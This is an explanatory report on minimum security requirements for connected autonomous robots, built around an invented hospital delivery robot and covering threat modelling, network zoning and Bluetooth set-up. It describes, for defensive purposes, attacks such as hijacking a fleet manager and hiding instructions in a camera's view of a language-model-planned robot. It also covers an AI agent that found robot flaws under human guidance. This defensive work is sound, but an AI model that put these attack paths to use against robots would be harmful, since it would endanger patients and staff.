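# Minimum security requirements for deploying connected autonomous robots

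## What a connected robot is connected to, and what a minimum requirement means

A connected robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves with some autonomy and exchanges data with other devices or services. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse carriers, four-legged inspection robots and the delivery robots used in some hospitals. They receive orders, software and data over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and the internet. Most of them could not work without these links, but the links also give outsiders a way in. An intruder can read or destroy files on a robot, as on an office computer, but can also look around a ward through its cameras or drive it at someone. Recorded Future (2026), a security intelligence firm, therefore advises companies to think of a robot as an endpoint on their network "with cameras, microphones, radios, cloud dependencies, and motors", and to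 buy and guard it accordingly.

A minimum requirement is a safeguard whose absence is reason enough not to deploy a robot, whatever the robot's other merits. Deciding which safeguards are minimum requirements starts with the robot's parts and the connections between them.

### The parts of a connected robot

The example throughout is an invented hospital delivery robot that weighs 60 kg, moves at up to 1.5 metres per second (a brisk walk) and carries medicines and blood samples between wards. It calls lifts and opens doors over the hospital network. Staff set it up with a phone, a cloud service manages it, and an AI model interprets the pictures from its cameras. At full speed its kinetic energy is ½ × 60 × 1.5², or 67.5 joules, about what it would gain by falling 11 centimetres. A collision at that speed could well knock a frail patient down.

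The robot's sensors are cameras, a laser scanner that measures distances, a bumper, and counters on the wheels. The AI model classifies objects in the camera images as people, beds, trolleys or signs. The sensors take their input from a corridor that anyone can walk into, so a visitor can influence that input without using the network.

The planning computer combines the sorted pictures with a stored map and a destination, works out a route, and produces a speed and a direction many times a second. It usually runs an ordinary operating system such as Linux, with a lot of third-party software, and needs the same care as any server. A second, smaller computer drives the motors by converting commands such as "0.8 metres per second, bear left" into electric currents. On a well-designed machine, it also handles the safety functions, which reduce risk to people, such as the emergency stop or a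 speed limit near a person. If the planning computer can override these functions, whoever controls it also controls how fast a 60 kg robot moves towards a patient.

These parts communicate through an internal message system, which engineers call middleware. The best-known is ROS, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a set of tools and a message service that runs on top of an operating system. When one program publishes "obstacle at two metres", every program that subscribes to that topic receives it. This is safe only as long as outsiders cannot join in. Limin Jia and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University count middleware among the three areas of greatest risk in robotics, along with the AI itself and a habit of putting function before security. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), mobile robots from MiR exposed their ROS messages on every network interface, including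 badly secured wireless networks and open wired ones. No barrier kept these messages inside the robot, so they were open to anyone on the same network.

A porter gives a new robot the hospital's Wi-Fi password from a phone a few metres away, using the robot's set-up radio, which is usually Bluetooth. The radio has to accept a connection from an unknown phone at least once, and it is difficult to decide when it should stop doing so. The phone app often does more than set up the robot. It may also show where the robot is, pause it, or let someone steer it by hand. The app runs on a phone that the maker does not control and the hospital may not own.

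The maker's cloud is a set of servers that the maker runs or rents. It holds customers' accounts, sends out new software, and stores maps, logs and sometimes pictures. The robot typically opens a connection to the cloud and keeps it open. Commands come back over the same connection, so a hospital firewall that blocks unexpected incoming traffic will normally let them through. The fleet manager is the program that assigns jobs to many robots and decides which of two robots waits at a narrow corridor. Some hospitals might run one on their own server, but the example robot's fleet manager runs in the cloud service. The reach of a compromise is the number of robots, people and systems affected when an attacker gains control of one key, account or machine. An intruder on the porter's phone may reach one robot, but an intruder in the fleet manager may reach every robot in the building and perhaps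 other hospitals' robots too.

The robot is also connected to a human operator, who watches a screen and takes over when a bed blocks the way. A thief who steals the operator's login gains the same control. Finally, the robot is connected to the building's own systems, including lifts, automatic doors and the fire alarm. It sends requests to the lift controller, and the fire alarm may signal all robots to leave the corridors. If the robot has permission to open the pharmacy door, anyone who controls the robot can open that door too, so the hospital should guard the robot as carefully as a pharmacy key.

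### Safety, security and the checks in between

Safety is protection from harm by accident or malfunction, and security is protection from deliberate interference. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), a paper on an early catalogue of robot flaws, distinguishes them by direction, with safety concerning the damage a robot may do to its surroundings and security the disturbance its surroundings may cause to the robot. Either kind of failure can lead to the same accident. The example robot might hit a patient because its wheels slipped on a wet floor, which is a failure of safety, or because a stranger sent the command, in which case security failed first. Safety tests generally assume that commands are genuine, so a robot can pass all of them and still be dangerous under an intruder's control. The 2019 paper therefore treats security as a precondition of safe operation,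 which seems right for this robot, though it would be an overstatement for a machine with no outside connection.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. A forum discussion among robot developers, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, quoted the list's own description of its entries as an identifier, a short description and some references, with nothing on risk, impact or repair. Newer entries can include more, but a hospital still cannot tell from a CVE number alone whether the flaw could make its robot hurt somebody.

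Two kinds of check help prevent strangers from controlling a robot's motors. Authentication checks who is sending a command, such as whether a phone really belongs to the porter. Authorisation checks what that party may do. The porter may send the robot to Ward 4, for example, but may not raise its speed limit. It is easy to build authentication and forget authorisation. A cloud service that checks every login carefully but lets any customer with an account command any robot has hardly any authorisation.

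Someone who gets past both may gain root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system. An intruder with root access on the planning computer can switch off any safeguard that runs there, including the logs that would show the intrusion. This is the main reason to keep the safety functions on separate hardware.

These checks belong at trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The Bluetooth link, the cloud connection and the line to the lift controller are all trust boundaries. Less obvious ones are the camera, which takes in images from a public corridor, and the cable between the planning computer and the motor computer, even though both computers sit inside the same casing.

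### Three senses of "foreseeable"

Nobody can demand that a robot withstand everything, so requirements are usually limited to what a competent maker or operator should have foreseen. People use "foreseen" in three senses, and each calls for different safeguards.

The plainest sense covers the conditions in which the robot is used, none of which depend on an attacker. A hospital has wet floors, lifts where the Wi-Fi drops out, glass doors, crowds at visiting time and patients who move slowly or unpredictably. It will also keep the robot for years, during which researchers will find new flaws in its software.

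Ordinary people also misuse robots without meaning harm, often because they want to get on with their work. A ward shares one login and tapes it to the screen. A technician leaves set-up mode on to save time at the next visit, someone moves the robot to the guest Wi-Fi because the signal is better there, or a child climbs onto the robot. Any maker who had watched a ward for a week would expect such misuse, though makers sometimes call it the user's fault. A safeguard that works only when everyone follows the manual will fail in ordinary use.

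In a deliberate attack, the attacker can time a failure to coincide with a hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example robot loses its connection on one trip in 1,000 and that somebody steps close in front of it on one trip in 100. If the two events are independent, they coincide on about one trip in 100,000, which a safety engineer might accept. But an attacker with access to the camera feed can watch for the person and then cut the connection, so the coincidence is no longer rare. Failure rates are therefore a poor guide to deliberate attack, although they work well for the first sense of the word and tolerably for the second.

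A maker has to foresee the kind of attack but not its details. It is enough to expect that someone within radio range will try to send commands, or that someone will try a published flaw on a robot that has not been patched. How much skill to expect of the attacker is harder to settle, and the answer has been changing. IOActive (2026), a security firm that took part in the work, describes tests on consumer robots in which an AI tool received only each product's name and access to it, with no documentation or earlier research. It concludes that the need for specialist knowledge no longer protects robots as it once did. IOActive sells security assessments and so has some interest in that conclusion, but relying on attackers not to understand robots is now a weak defence.

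A minimum requirement has to hold under all foreseeable conditions. These are the intended use, the likely misuse, the setting and the attacks that a competent party should expect.

### Why a minimum is different from best practice

Best practice is open-ended because there is always another test to run or alarm to install, and a sensible buyer weighs each against its cost. A minimum requirement has to be met regardless of such trade-offs. If any phone in the corridor can steer the example robot, the robot fails the requirement even though it saves the porters six kilometres a day, because that saving does not limit who else can steer it.

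RAND, the policy research organisation, judges that in most contexts the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks, and that existing best practices for such systems could mitigate those risks "if properly applied". That condition matters because makers and buyers can leave out these practices, even though the methods are largely known. A minimum requirement makes part of best practice mandatory.

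A safeguard can be treated as a minimum requirement if its absence would let a foreseeable attack or mistake do serious harm with no other protection to prevent it, and if a competent maker could supply it today. Requiring authentication from anyone who makes the robot move meets both conditions, but requiring flawless software fails the second. A reward scheme for researchers who report flaws is well worth having, but it is a best practice rather than a minimum requirement because a robot can be safe enough without one.

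One objection to minimum requirements is that makers tend to meet the list and stop. That does happen with checklists, but makers who currently do less than the list would at least have to do more. A more serious objection is that keeping a useful robot out of a hospital also harms people, such as the porter with a bad back and the patient whose sample arrives late. This is a good reason to keep the list short and leave off anything that merely looks prudent, but not to waive an item on a short list, because the patients and visitors whom the robot might hit never agreed to trade their safety for these benefits.

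### Who owes it

A minimum requirement can fall on the maker, the installer or the operator. The maker writes the software, issues the keys and runs the cloud. The installer connects the robot to a particular network, gives it rights over certain doors and lifts, and closes set-up mode afterwards. The operator manages the staff accounts, allows time for updates and decides whether the robot runs at all. "Operator" here means the organisation that uses the robot, in this case the hospital, and not the person at the screen. The law in Europe and the United States assigns some of these duties, but the practical division comes before the legal one.

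Some manufacturers have tried to leave security entirely to users. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post from 2018, recounts conversations with unnamed manufacturers at ROSCon, a conference for ROS developers. One said of security, "we leave that up to the user"; another said its robots had no flaws. The post is old and anecdotal, and it was written to recruit people to a scheme for reporting flaws, so it cannot show how common the attitude was. Leaving security to users fails because they cannot fix every flaw themselves. A hospital can put the robot on a separate network, but it cannot add a missing authentication check to software it cannot change, so each duty has to fall on a party that can carry it out.

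Security duties also get missed when several parties share them. For example, a maker might ship every robot with the same password and expect the installer to change it, while the installer assumes the hospital will, and the hospital doesn't know the password exists. Each minimum requirement therefore needs a named party responsible for it. The hospital can build very few of the protections itself, but it has the final check because it can refuse to switch the robot on.

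### How common the flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to DEF CON, a large annual gathering of hackers, opened a database of robot flaws to the public on 2 December 2026. It lists flaws that are already on the public record, and it covers drones and the AI software that such machines run on as well as robots. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

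| Finding | Records | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 | 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | 79.1% |
| Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 255 robot records | 49.8% |
| Judged able to have serious physical safety effects | 81 | 255 robot records | 31.8% |

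Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 probably require an account or a program already on the machine, because that is usually the remaining category in schemes for scoring flaws.

These are disclosed flaws, not attacks, and the group stresses that the last row is its own judgement of what could happen. Modern Robotics mentions only one condition for including a flaw, that it has been publicly disclosed, and disclosure depends on where researchers look. A cheap robot that is popular with hackers may have dozens of records, while an expensive hospital machine that nobody has examined has none. The 79.1% is therefore a share of known flaws, most of them outside the robot category, not an estimate of how many robots an intruder could take over.

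The security firm VicOne helped to build the database, and CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* page, the group's entry on a site for hacking contests, lists the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as organisers of the group's hacking village. VicOne sells protection, so it gains when the danger looks large, although its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the programme vendor-neutral, and that may be true. The firm's commercial interest matters most for the 31.8%, which rests on opinion, and less for the network figures, which outsiders can check against the public records.

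The repair figures are the most useful to a buyer. The group found no confirmed evidence of a repair for 128 of the 255 robot records. Some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it, so the true number of open flaws could be lower. But 90% of the AI software records had confirmed repairs, and unannounced repairs would have to be far more common in robotics to explain the whole gap. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its delivery robot should not assume that a repair exists, and it needs safeguards that work in the meantime.

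## Working out which attacks to expect and which would be worst

The Robotic Hacking Community found confirmed repairs for only half of its robot records, so a hospital has to plan for attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed. It cannot guard equally well against all of them, so it usually needs a threat analysis to set priorities. The analysts list everything that connects to the robot, work out what an attacker could do at each connection, and rank the possible attacks. Universal Robots' *General Cybersecurity*, part of its robot manual, gives this task to the integrator, the firm that installs the robot, or to other qualified staff. The integrator knows which lifts and doors the robot will use but cannot see inside its software, so the maker has to supply part of the list.

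### The list of connections

*On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (Alshammari, Luo and Chen, 2024) gives a general plan of an indoor delivery robot, based on the manuals, datasheets and videos of 40 models made by 14 companies. The plan's less obvious parts include charging docks, pagers, smartwatches that call the robot, and radio beacons and ceiling markers that help it find its position. The researchers found a link to the maker's cloud in 30% of the models. The true share may be higher, because these public sources may not mention every link.

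For the example robot, assuming that it also has a mobile modem, the list looks like this:

| Connection | What passes over it | Why people overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital Wi-Fi | Jobs, logs, requests to lifts and doors | They seldom do |
| Set-up radio | Wi-Fi password, settings | It may stay on after set-up |
| Phone app and operator's screen | Steering, pausing, position | The phone may belong to a porter |
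| Maker's cloud | Jobs, new software, maps | The robot opens the connection itself |
| Mobile modem | Anything the cloud link carries | It does not use the hospital's network |
| Debug ports | Full control, for engineers | They sit behind a panel, or stay open by mistake |
| Technician's laptop | Diagnostics, software | It connects for a few hours a year |
| Lifts, doors, fire alarm | Requests, permissions, alarms | The buildings department runs them |
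| Neighbouring robots | Positions, right of way | They are the same make and seem trustworthy |
| Charging dock | Power, sometimes data | It looks like a plug |
| Cameras, scanner, ceiling markers | Pictures, distances, position | Few people think of light as an input |

Makers fit robots with cellular modems so that they can reach them when the Wi-Fi fails, but traffic sent through the modem bypasses a hospital's firewall. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot lawnmower whose modem the owner had no documented way to turn off. A modem can also protect against jamming. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft guide for ROS 2 developers, recommends having both Wi-Fi and a mobile link where possible, so that a robot stays in touch when someone jams one of them. The hospital needs to know about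 the modem before it buys the robot, and the maker needs to apply the same checks to both connections.

Engineers test machines during development through debug ports, which often give full control without a password. Moulard and colleagues rate an exposed debug port 15 out of 15 on their risk scale. They recommend closing the port, or switching off the service behind it, on any machine no longer in development.

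A maker cannot count on keeping any of these connections secret. Alshammari and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy or rent the same model and study it at leisure. They obtained the software of one commercial delivery robot, read its login code, and were able to alter its screens because nothing in the app detected tampering. An attacker who did the same might want to misdirect a delivery or swap its contents, drive the robot into people, or steal maps of the building.

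### Separating the robot from the hospital's network

An attack can travel either way along most of these connections. Malicious software on an office computer can scan the hospital network for the robot and try to exploit a published flaw. An intruder can also start with the robot, which may stand unattended in a corridor at night, and use it to get into the hospital's systems. Robots often carry the means to do so. The TurtleBot 3, a small teaching robot that Moulard and colleagues analyse in detail, keeps login keys for other computers and a cloud account in its file storage, where a thief could copy them. The delivery robot also holds a Wi-Fi password and permission to open doors, and it carries its radio and cameras past every ward on its route.

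IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, handles both directions by dividing a site into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. A conduit is a controlled link between zones, which ISA (2020), the professional society behind the series, describes as a "logical grouping of communication channels that share common security requirements". According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview by ISAGCA, the society's cybersecurity alliance, the standard requires or recommends keeping business computers separate from control systems. The same applies to safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices, and devices that connect through outside networks.

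The example robot fits several of those descriptions, so its parts should go into separate zones. The motor computer and its safety functions need their own zone inside the casing, apart from the planning computer and cameras. Phones and technicians' laptops form another zone, the lifts, doors and fire alarm form a separate one, and the fleet manager has its own outside the building. Patient records and office computers belong in a zone with no link to the robot.

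For each link, the installer then writes a short list of what may pass. For example, the robot may request a lift to a certain floor and the lift controller may report that the doors are open, but the robot may not read the controller's files or search for other machines. A hospital can enforce much of this by giving the robots a separate network, with a firewall that permits the listed connections and blocks everything else in both directions. Most hospital IT departments already know how to set this up. Without a separate network, one infected laptop could reach every robot on the site, so separation is a strong candidate for a minimum requirement.

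However, separation is a poor substitute for checks inside the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robot research, describes network isolation as the main defence of the first version of ROS, which had no real security of its own. SwRI's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Connected Industrial Robotics*, a page from an American research institute, finds that robotics systems typically rely on perimeter security and often have no further layers of defence behind it. This defence fails once an attacker gets inside, whether through the modem, a technician's laptop or a careless employee. ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a guide to the standard's risk assessment part, adds the threat of a disgruntled employee who still has access and is already behind the firewall.

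Zones also limit how many robots one compromise can affect. If 200 robots share one zone and one key, a thief with that key may command all 200. The maker can reduce that number to 20 by dividing the robots into ten equal zones, each with its own key.

IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker it is meant to withstand, as ISAGCA sets out:

| Security level | Protects against | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
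|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional violation | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

The standard applies this scale in three ways. The target level is what the owner decides a zone needs, the capability level is what a product can provide when staff set it up properly, and the achieved level is what the site has. If a hospital sets a target of 2 and buys a robot capable of 2, but lets a whole ward share one login, it cannot tell users apart and its achieved level is below 2.

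Level 1 is not meant to stop deliberate intrusion, so it is too low for a machine in a public corridor. ISAGCA's *Should ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 Be the Minimum for COTS Components?* reports that the society's own certification programme wants level 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components. A level 2 component can identify each user, verify where its messages come from, protect its test interfaces and give more assurance that its software comes from a trusted source. The programme certifies products and would probably gain from a higher minimum, but these requirements are modest, and each addresses a weakness in the connections listed for the example robot.

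### Checking each connection for threats

A list of connections shows where an attacker might get in but not what could happen next. To work that out, analysts check each connection against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials spell its name. On the link between the porter's phone and the example robot, spoofing means a stranger's phone passes for the porter's. Tampering means changing a message on its way, so that "Ward 4" becomes "Ward 9". Repudiation means being able to deny an action later, which is easy when a ward shares a login. Information disclosure would let an outsider read the list of deliveries, denial of service would keep the porter's commands from arriving, and elevation of privilege would give the porter's account a technician's powers.

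The full checklist quickly becomes long. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies it to a single ground robot whose plans come from a language model in the cloud. The paper's diagram contains 5 outside parties, 6 processes, 26 data flows and 3 data stores. Under the usual rules, two of the six threats apply to each outside party, all six to each process, three to each flow and four to each store. A complete check of this one robot would therefore involve 5 × 2 + 6 × 6 + 26 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 136 questions.

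Nagaraja and colleagues reduce the work by concentrating on six places where data crosses a trust boundary, such as the user's screen, the link to the language model and the wireless link to the robot. They find that very different threats arise at the same crossing. On the wireless link, an attacker may alter commands, distort sensor readings, or pass on instructions hidden in the camera's view. Specialists in network security, machine vision and language models might each have found one of these and missed the others. The researchers also trace three chains of attack from an entry point to unsafe movement. One succeeds because nothing between the user's request and the motors independently checks whether the plan makes sense. The chains build on published attacks, but the analysis was done on paper and leaves out systems with more than one robot, so it could not have revealed the takeover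 of a whole fleet.

Moulard and colleagues apply STRIDE to robots in general and then to the TurtleBot 3, which a user steers with a game controller. Unless the owner turns on the optional security features of ROS 2, any program that can reach the robot's messages can send it a speed command. With the features on, a stranger's program cannot, but someone who steals a legitimate program's keys still can. The builder therefore also has to store the keys in protected hardware and isolate the programs from one another. In another of their examples, a robot follows a person and speeds up as the person gets further away. A malicious tracking program from an outside supplier can make the robot speed up, without any break-in, by reporting a distance that is far too large.

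The same guide then gives each threat 1 to 3 points for damage, ease of repeating it, ease of carrying it out, number of users affected and ease of discovery, and adds up the points. Jamming the robot's long-range radio and stealing the cloud credentials stored on the robot both score 9, although the stolen credentials might give the thief access to much more than one robot. The theft scores two points more than jamming for users affected, but jamming scores two points more for ease of discovery. Because the scale stops at 3, an attack on a fleet of 200 robots can score at most two points more for users affected than an attack on a single robot.

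Scoring threats one at a time also misses how attacks combine, which attack trees are meant to show. Alias Robotics, a robot security firm, calls them a methodical way to describe a system's security by the paths an attack could take. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the steps that could lead to it branch out below. Where the tree branches, the attacker may need to complete just one of the steps or all of them.

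Suppose an attacker wants to make the example robot hit somebody at full speed. The attacker has to command the motors and defeat the speed limit that applies near people. With invented figures, commanding the motors takes 2 days of work through the set-up radio, 1 day through an operator's stolen login, or 20 days through the fleet manager. Defeating the speed limit takes 1 day if it runs on the planning computer. The attacker will choose the quickest branch at each step, so the attack takes 1 + 1 = 2 days. If the hospital improves its logins until stealing one takes 10 days, the attacker switches to the set-up radio and needs 2 + 1 = 3 days. If the maker instead moves the speed limit to a separate motor computer that takes 15 days to defeat, the attack takes 1 + 15 = 16 days. Stronger logins are still worth having, but in this tree the separate computer adds far more protection.

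### Starting from the worst outcome

STRIDE starts at the connections and works forwards, so it produces a long list of threats that vary greatly in importance. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed a method for critical infrastructure that works in the opposite direction, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Analysts begin by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network, so they spend little time on how likely a break-in is and concentrate on what the intruder could do afterwards. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article for the laboratory, gives electricity, water and gas supply as examples of the services the method is meant to protect.

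The method has four phases, all of which apply to a hospital. In the first, consequence prioritisation, the managers list the outcomes they could not accept. For the delivery robots, these might be many robots driving at patients at once, robots blocking the exits during a fire, or a thief using a robot to open the pharmacy.

The second phase traces what each outcome depends on. To move many robots at once, an attacker needs something that reaches many of them, such as the fleet manager, the service that sends out new software, or an administrator's account at the maker. The set-up radio isn't relevant to this outcome because it has a short range and reaches one robot at a time.

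In the third phase, the analysts take the attacker's place and work out what access and knowledge each step of the attack would require. An attack tree is a convenient way to record the answers. In the last phase, they look for changes that would prevent the outcome even after a break-in. The maker might build the motor computer so that no message from the cloud can raise its speed limit, or prevent any single account from commanding more than 20 robots.

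Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) describes the full process as a considerable undertaking that an organisation should repeat as time and resources allow. Most hospitals could not manage that for a delivery robot. But a buildings manager, a nurse, an IT specialist and someone from the manufacturer could work through the three outcomes above in a day, and the nurse would probably identify a fourth.

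### Ranking the same attacks in two ways

Analysts who start at the connections usually rank attacks by expected loss, which is how often an attack happens multiplied by what it costs each time. Ranking by worst outcome can give a different order. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 delivery robots depend on one cloud service:

| Attack | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected loss a year |
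|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming one robot's radio | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Taking over all 200 robots | 0.002 | 200 | 0.4 |
| The same takeover, ten times likelier | 0.02 | 200 | 4 |

Jamming has a higher expected loss than the takeover (0.5 against 0.4), but the takeover has a more severe worst outcome (200 against 1). A hospital that could afford only one safeguard would buy a backup radio link if it ranked the attacks by expected loss, or protection for the fleet manager if it ranked them by worst outcome.

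The order by expected loss is very sensitive to the estimated rates. The takeover's expected loss equals that of jamming if it happens 0.0025 times a year (once in 400 years) instead of 0.002 (once in 500). No maker could distinguish these rates by experience, since at either rate there is about a 98% chance of seeing no takeover in ten years. *Cybersecurity in Autonomous Machine Systems Development*, a 2019 report by Pentikäinen, Malm and Heikkilä from a Finnish research institute, notes that there is usually too little data to estimate either the probability or the consequences of an attack. It adds that a long record of use does not necessarily show that a system is secure.

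If takeovers become ten times as likely and jamming does not, takeovers rank first on both measures, with an expected loss of 4. If both become ten times as likely, jamming still has the higher expected loss, at 5 against 4. The first case is more plausible because taking over a fleet has required considerable knowledge of robots, which AI tools make easier to obtain, while jamming has never required much.

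The figure of 200 is also a low estimate, because it treats a hijacked robot as no worse than a jammed one. A hijacked robot can keep moving when a jammed one should stop, and a hospital that can send a porter in place of one robot may not have enough porters to replace all of them. If each hijacked robot counted as 2 units instead of 1, the takeover would have an expected loss of 0.8 and come first in both rankings even at the original rate.

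IEC 62443 allows both approaches. According to ISAGCA's guide, the initial assessment commonly sets the likelihood of an attack at one, as the Idaho method does, to find out which consequences need attention. A detailed assessment then estimates likelihoods, and the guide warns that ignoring the uncertainty in these estimates can lead to dangerous decisions. Its sample scale labels anything that happens between once in ten years and once in a thousand years as "likely". Even the original takeover, at once in 500 years, would therefore count as likely, and an engineer who designs safety systems for chemical plants would not consider that rate especially small.

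### Whether worst cases have a limit

Someone can always think of a worse case. For example, the 200 robots might attack during a fire, while the lifts are out of order, on a night when half the staff are ill. If analysts treat every such scenario as certain, each one seems to justify any expense, and the budget ends up depending on who can imagine the worst scenario. Expected loss is less prone to this problem because each added coincidence makes the scenario less probable.

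How much harm an attack could do depends partly on the robots' physical limits. An intruder cannot make a robot heavier or drive it faster than its motors allow. Each robot can open only the doors it has permission to open, and there are only 200 robots. The maker can lower some of these limits. For example, reducing the top speed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second would reduce a robot's maximum kinetic energy to a ninth. But this works only if the intruder cannot change the speed limit, and a physical limit on each robot does not determine how many people a fleet could hurt.

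The Idaho method also requires the analysts to find a route by which an attacker could cause the outcome. If the robot can receive a fire alarm but has no connection through which it could silence one, they can rule out silenced alarms. This conclusion depends on a complete list of connections, so an undeclared modem could make it wrong.

Severity scales also limit how high a scenario can score. In ISAGCA's sample scale, the highest category for harm to people is a death or a major incident in the community, so making a scenario more elaborate can't raise its rating once it reaches that category. The drawback is that one death and twenty deaths can get the same rating, much as the ROS 2 scores were nearly the same for one robot and 200.

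For minimum requirements, the most convincing reply is that it is enough to know that the worst case would be intolerable and that a competent maker could prevent it, even if nobody knows exactly how bad it would be. Giving every robot its own key costs the same whether a takeover would cost 200 units or 2,000, so exaggerating the damage does not make the safeguard more expensive. The objection still applies to expensive safeguards, such as a second, independent control system for a fleet of slow robots. For those, even a rough estimate of likelihood is better than none.

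### How much skill to expect of an attacker

The likelihood of a takeover depends heavily on how many people can carry one out. The tests that IOActive described, in which an AI tool was given only each product's name, come from a study that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in March 2026. They used an AI agent, a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of steps, to examine a lawnmower, a window cleaner, and a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk.

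The agent found each robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses, and developed working attacks where feasible. A human operator guided the work throughout and stepped in for safety when the tests extended to the makers' cloud servers.

The team reports 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. They rated 30 of these critical or high in severity. The work took about 7 hours in total, or roughly 3 if three agents worked at once. The team estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours for the same work.

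That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 33 hours are an estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that their timings "do not represent controlled measurements". The agent's time covers validating most of the flaws, but not all. In the study's one real human comparison, a separate team examined the exoskeleton and obtained similar results in about 5 hours, whereas the estimate implies an average of 11 hours per robot. The exoskeleton may have been the easiest of the three, or several people may have worked at once during those 5 hours, but the agent's advantage may also be much smaller than the estimate suggests. The researchers also write in the paper's summary that finding the flaws would previously have required months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 33 hours.

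The total of 38 flaws is also somewhat too high. The team found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading code and had no working attack for them. It saw one of the window cleaner's flaws only once and could not reproduce it, and inferred another from a chip's usual settings. Two more concern data protection law, and an intruder could not use them. That leaves 32, which is still a lot for three products.

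Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent and makes a product for protecting robots, so they have a commercial interest in the agent appearing capable and in robot owners worrying about attacks. They also tested robots with very basic faults, such as accepting commands from anyone within radio range, so the study cannot show how well the agent would work against a well-defended hospital robot. The claim that anyone with access to such tools can now do this work is untested, because specialists guided the agent and the study included no group of beginners.

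These criticisms don't undermine the finding that matters most for a hospital, which is that the agent found serious flaws in three unfamiliar robots within a working day. AI models have improved since then, so the result is more likely to understate than to overstate what an attacker can do now. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems built working attacks from published descriptions of flaws for an average of $2.77 each. That research was not specifically about robots, but if attacks on robots cost anywhere near that amount, every published, unrepaired robot flaw is a foreseeable route of attack.

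This blurs the line between levels 2 and 3 in IEC 62443, which depends partly on whether the attacker has generic or specialised skills. Someone with generic skills can now get much of the specialised knowledge from an AI agent. ISAGCA warned in 2021 that the gap in ability between nation states and other attackers can shrink over time. The attacker to plan for has ordinary computing skills, an AI agent, a rented robot of the same model and about two days to work. For the example robot, level 2 is the lowest target that can be justified in any zone. There is a good case for level 3 in the fleet manager, the software update service and the motor computer, where a break-in would reach the most robots or do the most harm.

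## Who can command the robot from nearby

An attacker with an AI agent and a rented robot of the same model may not need the internet to attack the hospital's delivery robot. A visitor in the corridor is within radio range, and someone in the car park may be too. The hospital's firewall inspects only traffic that crosses the network, so it can't block a command sent directly from a phone to the robot. The robot itself has to check that whoever sends a command is authorized, starting when a porter first connects it to the Wi-Fi.

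### How a robot learns the Wi-Fi password

A new robot usually has no keyboard, so it gets the Wi-Fi password from a phone over Bluetooth. Most robots use Bluetooth Low Energy, a version designed for short messages and long battery life. The exchange takes five steps, and the robot or the maker's cloud has something to check at each.

The robot should announce over the radio that it is ready for set-up only after someone has pressed a button on its body, and only for a few minutes. The press shows that someone is at the robot, not just within radio range. This gives little protection in a public corridor, where visitors can press the button too, so the example robot's button should be behind a locked panel. Once the robot has an owner, pressing the button should not be enough on its own to give it a new one.

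Next the phone connects and pairs with the robot, meaning the two devices agree on a key to encrypt what follows. The simplest kind of pairing requires no action from the user, so the robot cannot tell the porter's phone from a stranger's. A safer robot shows a new six-digit code on its screen each time, and the porter types it into the phone. There are a million possible codes, so if the robot allows five guesses per button press, a stranger has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code on each press. If the robot has no screen, the maker can print a QR code under the panel containing a long secret unique to that robot.

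The phone then sends the network's name and password. A Wi-Fi name has at most 32 bytes and a password normally has 8 to 63 characters, so the robot can reject anything longer before processing it. The robot also has to treat both purely as text. Set-up programs often pass them to a script, a short list of commands for the operating system. Programmers have known for decades how to do this safely, but if they are careless, the operating system may run part of a password as a command.

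After that, the set-up program saves the details and joins the network. It only needs permission to change the Wi-Fi settings. If it runs with root access, a stranger who exploits a bug in it can take control of the whole computer.

Finally, the robot contacts the maker's cloud, the cloud records who owns it, and the robot closes set-up.

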